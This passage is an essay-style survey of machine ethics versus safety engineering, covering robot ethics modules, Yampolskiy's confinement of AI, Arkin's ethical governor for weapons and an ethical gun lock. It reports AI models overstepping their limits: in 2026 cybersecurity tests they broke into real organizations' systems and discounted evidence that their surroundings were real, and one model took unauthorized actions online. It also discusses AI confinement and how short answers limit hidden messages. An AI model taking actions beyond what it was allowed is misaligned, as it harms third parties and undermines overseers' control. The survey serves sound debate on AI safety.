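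Robbins later developed the idea of restricting the setting under the name "envelopment", which Formosa and Ryan discuss. A dishwasher works inside a closed box, so it cannot hit anyone with a plate, as a humanoid robot at a sink might. To envelop an AI system, its makers must know its training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries. For self-driving cars, the box would be a zone closed to human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, with signs that the cars can read in any weather.

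Formosa and Ryan object that if self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, keeping them in special zones leaves everyone else exposed to the worse drivers. The zones would not be perfectly predictable either, since an animal could get in or a car could break down in front of another. The strength of this objection depends on the machine. A hospital could reserve a service corridor for delivery robots with little disruption, but a city could not close most of its streets to pedestrians.

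The complexity argument has its own weakness. An ethics module is also software, so engineers who cannot predict the robot need some reason to think they can predict the module. One solution is to keep the module small and separate from everything else. Dennis and Fisher describe a system called Ethan, which its developers tested on unmanned aircraft scenarios. In an emergency, a planning program proposes several plans and labels each with the principles it would violate, such as a rule of the air or the rule against hitting people. Ethan then chooses the least bad plan according to a fixed ranking.

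Ethan's developers used model checking, which examines every state a program can reach, to verify that Ethan would choose a plan that violated a principle only if all the other plans were worse. The planner can remain unpredictable because its proposals must pass through a checker that people can verify. But the guarantee depends on correct labels. If the planner fails to recognize that there are people in a field, Ethan will approve a landing there.

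### The rescue-robot trials

The best-known experiment on the hazards of an ethics module was meant to show that such a module could work. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) used small wheeled robots called e-pucks in an arena 220 by 180 centimeters, with a virtual hole 60 centimeters square in the way. One e-puck had to reach a goal without entering the hole. Another stood in for a human and could not detect the hole.

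Every half second, a program simulated about thirty actions that the first robot could take, looking ten seconds ahead, and scored the danger to each party. In the team's example, danger runs from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). Suppose a person is walking toward the hole. If the robot stands still, the danger is 0 for the robot and 10 for the person. If it crosses the person's path, they may collide at low speed, which scores 4 for each. The robot chooses the action that is least dangerous for the person, so here it risks the collision. If all the actions leave the person equally safe, it protects itself.

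On its own, the robot always avoided the hole. When the team added one proxy human, the robot intercepted it in every run and then continued to its goal. In 33 further runs, the team sent two proxies toward the hole from equal distances. The robot saved at least one in about 58 percent of these runs, including both in 9 percent, and neither in the rest. On his blog, Winfield (2014) describes one such failure as "really great dithering", in which the robot wavered between the two until it was too late.

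Many of the rescues depended on luck. The robots never started at exactly the same place or time, so the program sometimes detected danger to one proxy slightly earlier and sent the robot to help it. The team could have added a rule for breaking ties but chose not to, because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds.

These failures are weak evidence that ethics modules are dangerous. Without the module, the robot would have driven to its goal and probably saved nobody. Its hesitation lost some possible rescues but endangered nobody who had been safe. Since the two proxies were identical, even a coin toss would have ended the hesitation. Going by Miller and colleagues' argument, a faster robot would have saved more.

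The trials that succeeded give more reason to worry. Ordinary safety engineering tries to keep a robot from running into people, but Winfield's rule lets it head for someone when its simulation predicts something worse will happen otherwise. This worked in the arena, where an external tracking system supplied every robot's position and the proxy swerved away at the last moment. In a hospital, a robot that misjudged where someone was going could knock over a patient who had been in no danger.

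Machine ethicists disagree about whether an ethics module should ever have this power. In the joint reply, Poulsen says safety should always come first. His example is an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user take the controls, but takes them back if the user is about to hit something. In the same paper, the Andersons give the contrary example of a robot that rightly pushes a child to the ground to stop him from running in front of a car. Poulsen's rule removes most of the hazard, but it would also forbid the robot from pushing the child.

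### One changed line of code

An ethics module could also do harm if somebody altered it. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) imagine a robot assistant whose owner is playing a shell game against a swindler. The robot can see through the cups, so it points to the one with the ball.

They built a version of this game with two Nao robots and two marked spots on the floor as buttons. One button brought a reward and the other a penalty. The Nao playing the human had to choose without knowing which was which, but the experimenters told the other Nao, its assistant, which button brought the reward. About once a second, the assistant considered five actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing to either button. It predicted where both robots would end up after each action, assuming the human would follow its pointing.

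The program then scored each outcome for each robot. The score, *q*, depends on *d*, the robot's final distance from the wrong button:

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

When distance is measured in meters, a robot that ends up on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one that ends up a meter away scores almost 1. One line of code determines whose score the assistant tries to maximize, and Vanderelst and Winfield produced three different assistants by changing that line.

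| Version | What it maximizes | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Pointed out the right button when the human headed for the wrong one |
| Competitive | Its own score | Went to the right button itself, whatever the human chose |
| Aggressive | The human's score with a minus sign in front | Directed the human away from the right button, and did nothing if the human was already heading for the wrong one |

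Reversing the sign in this program creates a different kind of danger from removing the guard on a lawn mower. The machine then works toward its user's loss, using all the information it previously used to help.

Still, a swindler who can program could write an aggressive robot from scratch. The line of code Vanderelst and Winfield changed was harmful only because the rest of the program could predict what the human would do. A robot without an ethics module might have the same ability, because predicting where people are going also helps it avoid them. So the experiment is a warning about any robot that can model its user well. It counts against ethics modules in particular to the extent that they need more knowledge of the user than other software does. Vanderelst and Winfield think they will, since an ethical robot must eventually understand people's preferences, emotions and weaknesses.

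They still favor building ethical robots but deny that engineering alone can prevent misuse. A robot could check its rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed. They doubt this would stop a determined designer or hacker, so they also want regulation and legislation.

The Nao that played the human was programmed to always follow the assistant's pointing. Real people might be more skeptical, though there is evidence that robots influence them. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of AI advisors in military decisions, reviews earlier laboratory work on this influence. In one experiment, people who had worked with an industrial robot were more willing to break a moral rule for the greater good. In another, people obeyed robots in positions of authority about as much as they obeyed humans. These findings also bear on van Wynsberghe and Robbins's preference for systems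 like Corti, because an operator with the automation bias that Vallor describes would be a weak safeguard.

### Yampolskiy's alternative

In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2013) argues for replacing machine ethics with safety engineering. He argues that no moral code could satisfy all of humanity, because ethical norms are not universal. He adds that a machine with human-like moral performance would sometimes act immorally, as people do, and that nobody should accept this from a machine they design. He wants machines that are "inherently safe and law abiding".

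Yampolskiy proposes to confine a powerful AI system so that it can exchange only authorized information with the outside world. People would ask it only "safe questions", meaning questions they could eventually answer without it. For example, a scientist might have two equally promising cures for cancer that would each take three years to test. The scientist could ask the system which to test first. A wrong answer would delay the cure by three years, but the scientist would still find it. The answer also fits in a single bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message. If a system can design its own successor, he wants each generation to produce a proof of its safety that people can check.

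In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he compares this approach to product design, where the concern is whether the product meets its specification. A drone could find possible targets, but a person would have to decide whether to fire. He fears that a machine with moral authority over people would be like an immortal dictator, since nobody could punish it or take back its power.

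This is mainly an argument against full ethical agents, in Moor's sense, and against machines much more intelligent than people, and Nao is neither. But Yampolskiy also writes that no machine should make any non-trivial moral judgment about people, which seems to rule out even Nao's decision to report a patient to her doctor.

Yampolskiy's own proposal still requires some of these judgments. A law-abiding hospital robot would have to apply privacy law before telling anyone about a missed dose. Software that checks an action against legal rules is an ethical-control system, even if its designers call it safety engineering. Yampolskiy also concedes in the interview that safety engineering can work only for machines that are not fully autonomous. He thinks fully autonomous machines can never be safe and that nobody should build them, although he does not expect to persuade the world. His main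 disagreement with machine ethicists is therefore about how much autonomy to give machines.

Yampolskiy would restrict research that could lead to artificial general intelligence, but he has no objection to programs that sort mail or check spelling. Like Joy, he can still sound like a Luddite in the popular sense, because his paper also quotes Kaczynski and ends with Samuel Butler's 1863 call to destroy every machine.

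### Robots and models with written principles

Robots and language models with written principles can be tested much more widely than Nao, which had only a few actions. In Sermanet and colleagues' tests of robot constitutions, the model disagreed with people in about one case in six, even with the best constitution. That is far too often for the model to be a robot's only protection, but as an extra layer it could catch mistakes that a collision sensor would miss, such as leaving the stove on.

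Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could answer that leaving the stove on is a safety problem, and that the stove needs an automatic shutoff. They would be right about the stove, but a general-purpose robot may also handle candles, bleach and power tools, and nobody can fit a shutoff to everything it might touch. The result also weakens Sharkey's argument for keeping robots out of social roles, because that argument rested on what robots could understand in 2017. But the result does not show that a robot would judge well over months of looking after a child.

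Anthropic's Claude models, which are trained on written principles, went through a harsher test by accident in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that three models broke into the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic found the break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem with its own models, and it first disclosed them on July 30.

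In September, Anthropic published an assessment covering four incidents. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned because they pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment. It also hired METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate.

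A supporter of safety engineering can point out that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, whatever principles the models had learned. An isolated environment is the kind of restricted setting that van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend, but here the isolation failed without anyone noticing. The models' own judgment was then one of the few remaining protections, and it failed too.

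The incidents do not test all the models' usual restraints, because Anthropic had switched off the cybersecurity safeguards that come with its released versions. The number of runs also cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because a model in a properly isolated run had no real system to break into, however reckless it was.

Developers cannot always isolate a model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions online after the testers had intentionally given it internet access. Many useful products need the same access, so their developers must rely on some combination of external controls and the model's own restraint.

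Microsoft proposes to put obedience to people first. Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wants systems that are subordinate and controllable. The company's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown, and it must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so no results show whether models would follow it. The company plans a revised version to guide development from 2027.

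The draft code resembles Yampolskiy's position in treating the machine as a tool under human command, but it is a set of written principles, the method machine ethicists favor. If models followed it reliably, it could prevent the kind of recklessness Anthropic described. It would help less with the patient who refuses her medicine. She may tell the robot to stop reminding her and to tell no one she has refused, while her doctor has told it to report missed doses. Putting human control first does not determine which of them the robot should obey. Someone would have to add a rule that weighs her health against her right to refuse.

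## Arkin's ethical governor and the case against using it in war

Ethical-control systems have met the fiercest opposition when proposed for weapons, which may kill someone if they judge badly. Ronald Arkin thinks war is also where these systems could do the most good. In 2006 Arkin, who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Georgia Tech, asked the US Army to fund software that would hold a robot weapon to the laws of war. The journalist Paul Hyman reports in Communications of the ACM that Arkin received $300,000 over three years. He spent the first year surveying soldiers, roboticists and policymakers, and the next two designing and building a prototype.

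### How the governor clears or blocks a shot

Arkin named the governor after the device that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep them running within safe limits. The software sits between the robot's control program and its weapons. The control program can propose to fire at anything it has identified as an enemy, but the weapons stay locked until the governor sets a variable called permission-to-fire to true.

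The robot's recognition software must first assign each possible target to a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and give a number for how certain it is. Before the mission, people set a minimum certainty for each class. If the certainty is below the minimum, the robot may not attack the target, but it may move to get a better view. The governor also turns sensor data and mission information into short statements, such as "target within kill zone".

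It then compares these statements with a list of prohibitions. Most come from the laws of war and are permanent, while others are specific to one mission. Each prohibition is a logical formula. The rule protecting cultural property, for example, applies when the robot has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. If any prohibition applies, the system blocks the shot.

If no prohibition applies, the governor checks for an obligation to engage. Obligations come from the rules of engagement, which are troops' orders on when to use force in a particular operation. Arkin's team thought it inadequate for a robot to fire merely because nothing forbade it, so at least one obligation must apply. This limits the robot to the kinds of target that someone has told it to attack.

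The last step is the proportionality check. The governor takes the weapon most likely to destroy the target and checks each position from which the robot could release it. It discards any position where the blast would break a prohibition, for instance by damaging a hospital, and estimates the deaths and damage for the rest. If even the best position would cause too much harm, it repeats the search with a weaker weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, it blocks the attack. The prototype graded the military necessity of destroying a target from 1 to 5, and allowed no collateral damage at level 1, a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and a high amount at level 5. The team invented these limits for the demonstration.

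In symbols, the whole test is:

*P* = (λ ≥ τ) ∧ ¬(*F*₁ ∨ … ∨ *F*ₘ) ∧ (*O*₁ ∨ … ∨ *O*ₙ) ∧ (*H* ≤ *L*)

Here *P* is permission to fire, λ is the certainty of the identification, and τ is the minimum certainty required. Each *F* is a prohibition and each *O* is an obligation. *H* is the expected harm, and *L* is the most harm the target's military necessity allows.

### Enemy soldiers in a cemetery

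In September 2006 the Associated Press reported that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) used the event as a test case in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, and Arkin's team also ran the governor on it.

In the simulation, a drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs patrols a zone where its orders allow it to attack. It identifies a gathering of enemy soldiers in a cemetery with at least the minimum required certainty, and the control program proposes to fire. The governor records that the target is inside the kill zone and close to a cultural landmark, so the prohibition on attacking cultural property applies. The governor blocks the shot and reports which rule it applied, and the drone resumes its patrol. Because the governor checks the prohibitions before estimating harm, it makes no estimate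 in this case.

This matches what the human commanders did. But the rule protects the cemetery whether or not a funeral is taking place there. If the same men had buried their dead in an open field, the rule would not have applied, and the outcome would have depended on whether the sensors identified any civilian mourners.

In another scenario, the governor approves an attack. The drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition protects the convoy, and the rules of engagement require the drone to attack convoys. The governor rejects a release point from which the bomb would damage the hospital and selects one that spares both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. So even when the governor works as designed, it can approve an attack that kills civilians, within limits that people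 set beforehand.

### The responsibility advisor and its overrides

The responsibility advisor handles the system's interactions with its operators. Arkin's team designed it partly to make clear who is responsible for a wrongful killing, which critics doubt any software can do. Before a mission, the operator logs in with a military ID and the date of their last training, and picks a mission that a commander has already approved. The advisor shows the obligations to use force one at a time, with related cases from the news, and the operator must accept each obligation. It also shows any prohibition that has changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to take responsibility.

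During the mission, a person can reverse the governor's setting in either direction:

| Governor's setting | Does the operator override it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | The weapon stays locked |
| Do not fire | Yes | The weapon can fire, against the governor's rules |
| Fire | No | The weapon can fire |
| Fire | Yes | The weapon stays locked |

Logicians call this function "exclusive or". An override flips the setting. Stopping a shot and forcing one have very different consequences, so Arkin and colleagues give them different safeguards. One operator can stop a shot instantly, but forcing one requires two people to each send a coded authorization. Before they do, the advisor must explain which rules the shot would break, and the operator must check off each one. The system then notifies international authorities and US military lawyers.

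Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wise to leave out the override that lets operators force a shot, so that the system could err only by holding its fire. This is too optimistic, because although operators could no longer order unlawful shots, the governor could still clear a shot at someone the sensors had misidentified.

Another test case is based on a video in which an Apache helicopter fires on three men laying a roadside bomb, killing two and wounding the third. The pilot is then told to kill the wounded man. Under the governor's rules, a wounded fighter counts as a noncombatant, and the robot should call for friendly troops to take him prisoner. Anyone who still wanted to kill him would need a second person's code, and military lawyers would be notified. The governor looks most useful in a case like this, provided the robot can tell that the man is wounded.

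### Arkin's claim that robots could outperform soldiers

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin claims that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do in comparable circumstances, and that this would save civilian lives. He does not expect robots to behave perfectly in war.

He gives six reasons. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait until a target is confirmed, even if it may be destroyed while waiting. It could carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that penetrates walls. It could combine information from many sources faster than a person can. Fear and anger would not affect its decisions. It could avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin says this is partly why the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Finally,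 a robot working beside soldiers could report any crimes it observed, and its presence alone might discourage them.

Much of his evidence about soldiers comes from a survey by an Army mental-health team in Iraq in August and September 2006. The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers* gives the sample as 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines. About 10 percent reported mistreating noncombatants, and 17 percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Well over a third thought torture should be allowed to save a comrade or to get important information. On other questions, soldiers and marines differed:

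| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

These figures are disturbing, but they are little evidence of how often soldiers kill unlawfully. Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, explains that "mistreating" meant stealing from noncombatants, damaging their property unnecessarily, or hitting or kicking them. An armed drone would never do most of these things, so it would automatically do better than soldiers on this measure. Its characteristic failure would be killing the wrong person, and the survey has no figure for how often soldiers do that.

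The Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, told reporters that troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them. Her claim is hard to reconcile with the one in ten who admitted mistreating someone, but her distinction between thoughts and actions does apply to torture, since the survey asked only whether troops would allow it.

The survey also covers the wrong kind of war for Arkin's purpose. The troops surveyed were fighting insurgents, whereas he would use his robots in high-intensity wars between states and keep them out of counterinsurgency, where they would be more likely to encounter civilians. Arkin notes that atrocities also occurred in the two world wars, but he has no comparable survey of soldiers in a war between states.

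In his half of *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, a debate printed in Communications of the ACM, Arkin (2015) recommends the robots only for specialized missions such as clearing a room, countering a sniper or guarding a demilitarized zone. He wants them to work alongside soldiers rather than replace them. He supports a moratorium for now, and would not oppose a ban if the weapons proved unable to reduce civilian casualties. In *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, an interview with Weng (2017), he says the prototype was never meant to capture all the laws of war, and that his team avoided machine learning during missions because it feared a robot would start to generalize about whom to attack.

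### Telling combatants from civilians

Noel Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, argues that robots lack three things needed to distinguish combatants from civilians. The first is adequate sensing. Cameras and infrared sensors may detect a human being, but in his view they reveal little else, and British teenagers defeat surveillance cameras by wearing hoods. The second is a usable definition of a civilian. A program needs every element spelled out, but the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and a 1977 addition defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. The third is the common sense and battlefield awareness that soldiers use to fill such gaps.

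His example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles until it detects a radar signal. It then checks the signal against a database and dives on the radar if it is not friendly. The Harpy cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school.

The governor does not solve this problem. Sharkey calls it a "back-end system" because it reasons about facts that other systems must supply. In the cemetery test, for example, the simulation supplied the fact that the people were enemy soldiers.

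Arkin agrees that the problem is unsolved. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he counts it among the "profound technological challenges", along with recognizing fighters who are wounded or have surrendered. He expects robots to outperform soldiers eventually, "but not soon and not easily", and sees no fundamental scientific barrier. He argues that calling something impossible does not make it so, or there would be no supersonic aircraft or self-driving cars.

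Sharkey was too pessimistic about sensing. He thought that even limited visual discrimination in narrow settings might take decades, but the model that Sermanet and colleagues tested could already flag a lit stove in a kitchen as a hazard. His point about definitions has held up better. A man digging beside a road may be planting a bomb or clearing a drain, and whether a soldier may lawfully shoot him depends on which it is. Enemy fighters also have good reason to look like civilians, which makes them harder to identify than a household hazard such as a lit stove.

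The minimum certainty stops the robot from firing when the recognition software reports low certainty, but it is no safeguard when the software is wrong and reports high certainty. To choose a sensible minimum, an army would need to know how often the software is right when it reports, say, 95 percent certainty, in the places where the army will fight and against people trying to fool the software.

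Arkin's narrow missions make the task easier. Almost everyone in a demilitarized zone is a soldier, so the robot would rarely meet a civilian. But the governor would then have less to do, and a sentry gun with one or two fixed rules might behave much the same way. The hardest remaining case would be a soldier crossing the zone to surrender, and Arkin says robots cannot yet recognize surrender.

### Rules that call for judgment

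The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Sharkey divides applying this rule into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim that do the least damage once somebody has decided to attack. The US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat". The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. In his example, the software might reduce the number of children killed near a school from 200 to 50. He thinks only an accountable commander can judge whether the target is worth those 50 lives.

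The governor's search through weapons and positions addresses the easy problem. For the hard problem, it relies on the level of military necessity. Arkin told Weng that a human assigns this level, which answers part of the objection because the software does not have to judge a target's worth.

But people set the level for a kind of target before the mission, and in the convoy scenario they could not have known about the taxi. An officer watching the scene might wait ten minutes for the taxi to drive away. The governor's search compares weapons and release positions but does not include waiting as an option, and it clears the shot once it finds an attack within the limit.

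In *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons*, the computer scientist William Fleischman says the whole project has "an impossible goal". He cites Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, who argue that a complete formal system of moral reasoning would need a full description of every moral rule and every relevant fact. They allow that a program might handle part of ethics in a specific context. Fleischman replies that combat changes too quickly to be such a context.

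Arkin replies that a robot does not need all of a person's moral faculties to obey the law on a narrow mission. He is right that the standard Fleischman borrows is too high, since no soldier has a complete description of the facts either. But an abstract argument cannot settle whether a task such as clearing a room is predictable enough for a fixed set of rules.

Fleischman also argues that Kennedy and Khrushchev stepped back from nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis because they felt personally responsible and understood its horror. He asks readers to imagine a computer system with the same wisdom. The comparison is unfair to Arkin, who would leave decisions about going to war to people. But it highlights that the governor includes no reason to spare someone whom the law allows a soldier to kill.

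Arkin himself cites a study of 400 American soldiers in the Second World War, which found that only 15 percent had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, though 80 percent had the opportunity. Historians have disputed these figures. If they are even partly right, many soldiers hold back when they could lawfully shoot. A robot that fires whenever an obligation applies could therefore follow the law more closely than soldiers do and still kill more people, most of them enemy soldiers.

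### Ideal robots and real soldiers

Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney write that doing better than soldiers "appears to be a low standard", though an important one to meet. Critics object that Arkin compares today's soldiers with what robots might become. Sharkey argues that soldiers sometimes behaving unethically does not show that machines would do better.

*Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2009) reports that a semi-autonomous cannon belonging to the South African army malfunctioned in October 2007, killing nine friendly soldiers and wounding fourteen. In April 2008, early reports from Iraq claimed that armed ground robots had pointed their guns at friendly troops without any command. Later reports denied this but admitted malfunctions during testing. These machines had no governor, so the failures do not count directly against Arkin's design, but they show that a fair comparison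 of robots with human soldiers must include the robots' breakdowns as well as the soldiers' fear and anger.

Fleischman puts much of the blame in the *Vincennes* case on the ship's Aegis combat system. According to him, it gave the airliner a tracking label that it had used within the previous hour for a friendly fighter coming in to land. The airliner was climbing, but the crew took it for an enemy fighter descending to attack and shot it down, killing 290 people. A robot would not have shared the crew's stress, but a governor that relied on the same tracking data would have applied the laws of war as if the airliner were a fighter.

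Arkin replies that he is describing what research could achieve, which is why he wants a moratorium until somebody establishes whether the benefits are real. This reasonably answers the charge that he exaggerates what present robots can do, but not the complaint that he treats soldiers as though they could not improve. Arkin writes that war crimes have persisted despite new laws and better training, and he doubts that people can do much better under the pressure of modern combat. Sharkey would spend the money on finding out where soldiers' ethical reasoning fails and on training them better.

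Some evidence supports Sharkey. In the winter of 2007–2008, officers of an American infantry brigade in Iraq used film clips to lead their soldiers in discussions of battlefield ethics. Researchers surveyed 397 of the brigade's soldiers before the training and 421 afterwards. The share who reported damaging private property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 to 5.0 percent, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 percent. The study had no untrained comparison group, and soldiers may have learned what to say in a survey, but the change was large for a short course.

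Another alternative is for a person to use the governor. A remote pilot is already out of danger and could use the same sensors as a robot, so two of Arkin's six advantages do not require the machine to choose its own targets. Arkin and colleagues describe how, when a human controls the weapon directly, the system can warn of any rule the shot would break and require a second pull of the trigger. Arkin also welcomes research on ethical advisory systems for soldiers.

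Autonomous weapons should therefore be compared with a remote operator who has good sensors and the governor's warnings, and is much less likely than a frightened infantryman to shoot in self-defense. Arkin can fairly point out that drone crews have also killed civilians by mistake. His case for removing the human operator entirely then rests mainly on speed and freedom from human emotion and bias.

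### The smoke-screen charge

Fleischman also asks why anyone would fund such research. He suggests that one possible motive is to ease the consciences of researchers who take military money for work they know to be destructive. In his 2015 paper *Just say "no"*, he calls the governor an "ethical smoke-screen" because the promise of an ethical weapon makes autonomous weapons look acceptable before anyone can build the part that would make them ethical.

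Sharkey gives an example of this. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, arguing against a ban, cited Arkin's work as an ambitious effort to create algorithms for distinguishing combatants from civilians and judging proportionality. Sharkey objects that Arkin was not researching either problem and only suggested that machines would solve them one day. Sharkey slightly overstates the point, because the prototype did search for the least harmful way to attack. But he is right about distinguishing combatants from civilians, since the governor relies on that having already been done.

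Sharkey also objects to the vocabulary. In Arkin's design, a number called "guilt" rises whenever the system registers an ethical violation, for example when a strike does more damage than it predicted. When the number reaches a set maximum, the weapons lock. Sharkey compares this to a thermostat and suggests that "weapons disabler" would be a more neutral name. The lock would be just as useful under that name, but lawmakers would be less likely to think the robot felt remorse.

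There is less sign that the Pentagon used the research as cover. The grant was small, and Arkin told Hyman that researchers hand in such a project and "get little or no feedback". In 2012 the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, citing Arkin's work, warned that treating unmanned systems as moral reasoners "distracts from designing appropriate rules of engagement". If the Pentagon had wanted the research as cover, it would probably have spent more on it and praised it more.

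Arkin says he would prefer that nobody ever used lethal autonomous weapons. But he expects wars to continue and considers the present number of civilian deaths unacceptable. He adds that scientists cannot escape responsibility by refusing military money, because somebody will eventually use any useful research in a weapon.

This reply answers the charge about motives, but that charge would not show that the governor fails even if it were true. The reply is weaker against the charge about consequences. If armies will build the weapons anyway, having a governor ready would help, but nothing obliges armies to install one. When Hyman asked whether the Pentagon intended to use the system, Arkin said he did not know.

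### Simulated tests and the reports from Iran

Arkin's team tested the governor only in simulation, and the project ended around 2010. To test the responsibility advisor, an experimenter played an untrained user, and the advisor displayed the correct obligations and prohibitions in the cemetery and helicopter cases. These tests show that the software applies its rules correctly when it receives correct facts, but not whether a robot could gather those facts in combat or whether soldiers who used the advisor would break fewer laws. Arkin calls the work "baby-steps" and says he never meant the prototype for the field.

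A later version for health care has progressed further. It watches a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver, and intervenes if, for example, they start to yell at each other. Its rules come from occupational therapy instead of the laws of war. By February 2017 the team was testing it with people aged 50 or older, though not yet with Parkinson's patients. Success in these tests would not show whether a robot can identify a combatant.

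Recent fighting has not provided the missing test either. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes how Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the war that began on February 28, 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

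Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web (June 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

Arkin's claim is about robots that decide for themselves whether to fire and have a governor to check them, so a targeting aid under human command does not test it. But if the reports about outdated intelligence are correct, the strike points to a limit on what a governor could do. A governor would apply its rule against attacking a school only if its data showed that the building was a school.

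## Machines that overrule their users: the ethical gun lock

Arkin's governor would check a robot's decision to fire. A similar check in an ordinary gun could overrule the person holding it. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, propose a gun that locks when firing it would be wrong. Selmer Bringsjord also answered Bill Joy with a plan for hospital robots that take an action only if there is a proof that it is permitted.

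The proposal rests on a common argument for artificial moral agents: a machine able to judge its user's orders could refuse to take part in a crime. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use the film *Robot & Frank* to illustrate the problem. In it, a retired burglar talks his robot into helping him steal again.

Bringsjord and colleagues imagine an alternative history of the 2019 shooting at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. An AI system detects the rifle in the gunman's car as he drives to the store and alerts the Texas Rangers. The system will let the rifle fire only for certain purposes and in certain places. When he readies it in the parking lot, the system rules out self-defense and locks it. If he then attacks people with a knife, the Rangers may shoot him. Their guns have the same kind of lock, but it stays open because the shot is permissible.

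### Double effect, clause by clause

The software decides which killings are permissible by the doctrine of double effect, an old principle about actions that have both good and bad effects. Philosophers have long used it to justify self-defense. Bringsjord and colleagues state it as five conditions, all of which an action must meet. A police officer who shoots an attacker to save other people would have to satisfy them as follows:

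1. **The action is not forbidden in itself.** The software needs a ranking of actions from forbidden through neutral to obligatory, and firing the gun must rank as neutral or better.
2. **The good outweighs the bad** by more than a set amount, γ. Saving several lives at the cost of one would pass if γ is small.
3. **The agent intends only the good effects** and none of the bad ones. The officer must aim to save people and must not aim at the attacker's death.
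4. **The bad effects are not the means to the good ones.**
5. **The agent would rather not have to do it.** The officer must wish that the situation were different.

The fifth condition concerns what the officer would have preferred in other circumstances. This kind of reasoning is hard for computers, so Bringsjord and colleagues leave formalizing it for future work.

Their own example is hard to reconcile with the fourth condition, because they describe the Rangers as saving bystanders "by killing the criminal", which makes his death the means of saving them. Defenders of the doctrine usually answer that the officer aims only to stop the attacker and would be content if he survived. Whether the gun unlocks may therefore depend on whether a programmer described the shot as "killing" or "stopping".

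The third and fifth conditions depend on the officer's state of mind. An officer who hated the attacker and welcomed the chance to kill him would fail both, even though his shot would save the same people. That may be a sound judgment of his character, but it is a poor reason to lock his gun and let the bystanders die.

### The two simulations

Before it can apply the doctrine, the software needs a reason why killing is wrong. Bringsjord and colleagues say that it cuts the victim off from all of their future goals. They define "prevents" in a formal logic that can express what people know, want and intend. Person *x* prevents person *y* from reaching a goal when:

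- *x* knows that *y* wants the goal and intends to reach it
- *x* knows that *y* plans an action that will succeed unless *x* interferes
- *x* knows that a certain action of their own will block the goal
- *x* performs that action

The software forbids preventing another person from achieving their goals unless the doctrine of double effect permits it. Taken literally, this rule would forbid winning at chess, but the flaw matters less in a gun lock, which applies the rule only to firing the gun.

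In the first simulation, a program called ShadowProver took less than a second on an Apple laptop to prove that the attacker must not fire. It could not prove that the doctrine of double effect permitted the shot, so the gun locked. In the second, where shooting the attacker would save four police officers, ShadowProver took three seconds to prove that the lock must not engage. That is a long time in a gunfight, but nobody had tuned the program for speed, and faster hardware would help.

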